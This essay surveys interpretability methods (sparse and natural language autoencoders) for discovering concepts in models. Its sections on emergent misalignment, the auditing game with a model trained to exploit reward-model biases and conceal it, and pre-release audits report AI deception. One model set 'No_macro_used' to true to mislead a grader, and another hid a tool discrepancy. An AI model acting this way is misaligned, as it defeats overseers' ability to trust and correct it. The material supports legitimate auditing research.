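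A concept can also predict the outcome without being a useful hypothesis. Suppose speeches mentioning North Dakota come mostly from one party because that party held the state's seats at the time. The concept would predict party, even on held-out speeches from the same years, but we would learn little about partisanship from it. Speeches from other years would be a better test.

This is one of the few discovery tasks where an SAE-based method has been compared directly with simpler methods, and it outperformed both topic models and prompting. Movva co-wrote both the original work and the position paper that promotes it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

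### The persona latent

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to explain this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

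"Incorrect car advice" describes the training data but doesn't explain why the model became malicious in general. To look for a better explanation, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using ordinary pre-training text. They then searched it as follows:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record each latent's average activation.
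2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Add each candidate's decoder direction to the original model's activations. Keep the ten latents that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Name these ten by reading the texts that activate them most.

The latent that most strongly controlled misalignment ranked tenth. Its top examples were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and it was also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned such characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made them more active.

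The ranking made the search manageable, but steering experiments were needed to identify these latents. None of the nine latents whose activity rose more than latent 10's made the final list, and only four of the final ten ranked in the top 100.

Subtracting the toxic persona direction also suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than the effect of adding it to the original model, because subtracting it changed behaviour that was already occurring. The change in latent 10's activity separated all misaligned models from all aligned ones in the study. Choosing the best ten of 1,000 candidates probably exaggerates their measured effects somewhat, but the same latents worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

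Wang and colleagues had not specified a persona or sarcasm as the concept to find, but they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that brought it out. They therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A researcher who did not know about the misbehaviour could have read those 100 latents and become suspicious, but would have had no misalignment score to test them with.

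Latent 10 may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but showed more deception on other tests.

A simpler method might have suggested the same explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding incorrect answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or a character from a well-known jailbreak, so a reader could have guessed that personas were involved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space.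 Comparing average activations before and after fine-tuning might therefore have found a direction that controls the behaviour, without an SAE.

But such an average gives only one unnamed direction, while the SAE gave ten, each with its own examples and different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent caused factual errors. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, though they did not run a controlled comparison.

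*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar latents in other models. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell most seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But in every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those for refusal and empathetic language became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle of the layers studied. The persona result was already public, so these findings are better evidence that it generalises than that a blind search would find it again.

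### Counting the misses

Reports of successful discoveries do not show how many concepts a search missed. If a researcher reports five striking latents, there may have been five concepts to find or 500, and PCA might have found the same five. Researchers can avoid this problem with controlled rediscovery, in which they withhold a list of known concepts from training and then count how many each method finds.

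In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) looked for features in DINOv3 without choosing concepts first. DINOv3 divides each picture into patches, and they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patches from ImageNet, a general image collection. They then tested the latents on ADE20K, a different collection with hand-labelled objects such as people and toilets.

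For each class of object, they chose the latent that best predicted the label and used it to rank new patches. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every patch with the object ranks above every patch without it. A class counts as found in the table if it scored at least 0.3. The table also includes *k*-means, which sorts patches into clusters, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which rebuilds patches from directions with non-negative strengths.

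| Method | Variance explained on ADE20K | Active units per patch | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | 38% | 1 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 65% | 256 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 64% | 256 | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 79% | 379 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 30% | 6.5 | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 73% | 64 | 57.6% |

The L1-trained SAE found more than three times as many classes as PCA or SemiNMF, but it missed almost three quarters of all the classes. Some of its advantage over PCA may come from having many more candidates for each class, but that can't explain its lead over *k*-means, which also had 16,384 candidates.

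How well an SAE reconstructed activations was a poor guide to how many classes it found. The Matryoshka SAE without TopK explained only 30% of the variance, yet it found more classes than the L1-trained SAE, which explained 79%. The image model also mattered. A Matryoshka TopK SAE that Beattie and colleagues trained on another model, Perception Encoder, explained 85% of the variance but found only 9.2% of the classes.

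This is a much better test than a collection of anecdotes, because misses count and every method is tested on the same list. But it isn't completely blind, because Beattie and colleagues used ADE20K's training labels to choose the layer for each method and the best SAE. A researcher looking for unknown concepts couldn't do that. They also used labels to pick the latent for each class, so "found" means that a suitable latent exists, not that someone browsing 16,384 latents would notice it.

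They also tested the method on fish images, training SAEs on 56,300 of them and comparing the latents with ten labelled body parts in 4,600 others. By the same standard, the SAE found 70% of the parts. It recovered common parts more reliably than rare ones, which is a serious limitation if the unknown feature is rare.

The third experiment came closest to real research. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and took each latent's highest activation anywhere in an image. They then scored how well it separated the species:

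selectivity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

A latent with an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8, because it separates the species equally well whichever one activates it more. The species labels were used only at this stage, and the SAE received no information about which parts of the wing mattered.

A butterfly expert examined the five most selective latents for each of three pairs of look-alike subspecies. In every pair, three to five of these latents, including the top one, matched known distinguishing traits. These traits were the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The search also exposed a labelling error. The image labelled *H. melpomene* that most strongly activated one of these latents actually showed *H. erato*.

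The expert was a co-author who knew what the researchers hoped to find, and this experiment had no PCA or *k*-means baseline. The latents that matched no known trait could be noise or new discoveries, and there is no way to tell which from this experiment. Beattie and colleagues therefore present the work as a test of the method and leave new biological findings to future research.

### The auditing game

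Researchers can also train a language model to have a secret objective and ask others to find it, which is called an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. These biases included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

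Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and some used SAE latents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) later tested AI agents on the same task.

Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search the data for incriminating text. In a real audit, such text might be extremely rare, or there might be no single document that explains the behaviour.

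In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the auditing game with an SAE trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the target's odd behaviours; it had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

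The SAE did not reliably improve the auditor's chances of finding the objective under any conditions. It had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the idea of reward-model bias, so the auditor could find the biases without finding the objective behind them.

A far simpler method, searching the data from the first stage of training, worked well. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It was less successful when it could also search the data from later training, because it spent most of its time there.

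All of this concerns one model with one unusual objective. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and includes SAEs among the tools an auditor can use.

### Explanations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the new game mainly to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Like an SAE, an NLA learns to rebuild activations and needs no chosen concept, but it represents each activation as a short text instead of a list of active latents. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

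1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and produces a new activation.
3. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

If trained only on this objective, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on summaries written by Claude, which brought the variance explained to 30–40%. Further training raised it to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor appears to rely mainly on their ordinary meaning.

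Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the hidden motivation in the auditing game in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At a 12% success rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise the right report among mostly wrong ones.

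The result is harder to interpret because the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some information about the Oxford study, whereas the SAE was trained only on generic text. An auditor could also start from a copy of a real model, so the advantage is legitimate, but the result doesn't show that sentences are a better format than latents.

The choice of layer also relied on knowing the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know where to look might have chosen that later layer and missed the connection to reward models.

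### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA produced an explanation that wrongly quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Its explanation for a passage about Korean history included a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant throughout training.

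General themes were more reliable than specific details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Removing a true claim from an explanation tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

Researchers most want claims about what the model is considering, but these are harder to check than claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. The initial training may encourage such claims, because the summaries came from a prompt asking Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about". An SAE's latents can have misleading names, but each latent's value comes from a simple calculation on the activation vector. The verbalizer is an entire language model, so it could infer something plausible that the vector doesn't contain.

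Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a later method that links each internal pattern to a single word, which makes them easier to read than unnamed latents.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs while auditing models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference.

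This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Nobody had chosen this concept in advance. A simple search for English questions with foreign-language answers would have found the same examples, but someone would have had to think of running it.

In another example, from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite an instruction not to and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

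In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, SAE latents helped check an explanation that the NLA suggested. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced how SAE latents influenced the output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than a latent for the tool's 92 did.

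Compute is another reason to keep using SAEs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens or for monitoring a whole training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think SAEs or linear probes might need little enough compute for these tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved away from its original goal of explaining whole models by breaking them into understandable components, and towards detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention and finding its causes (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.
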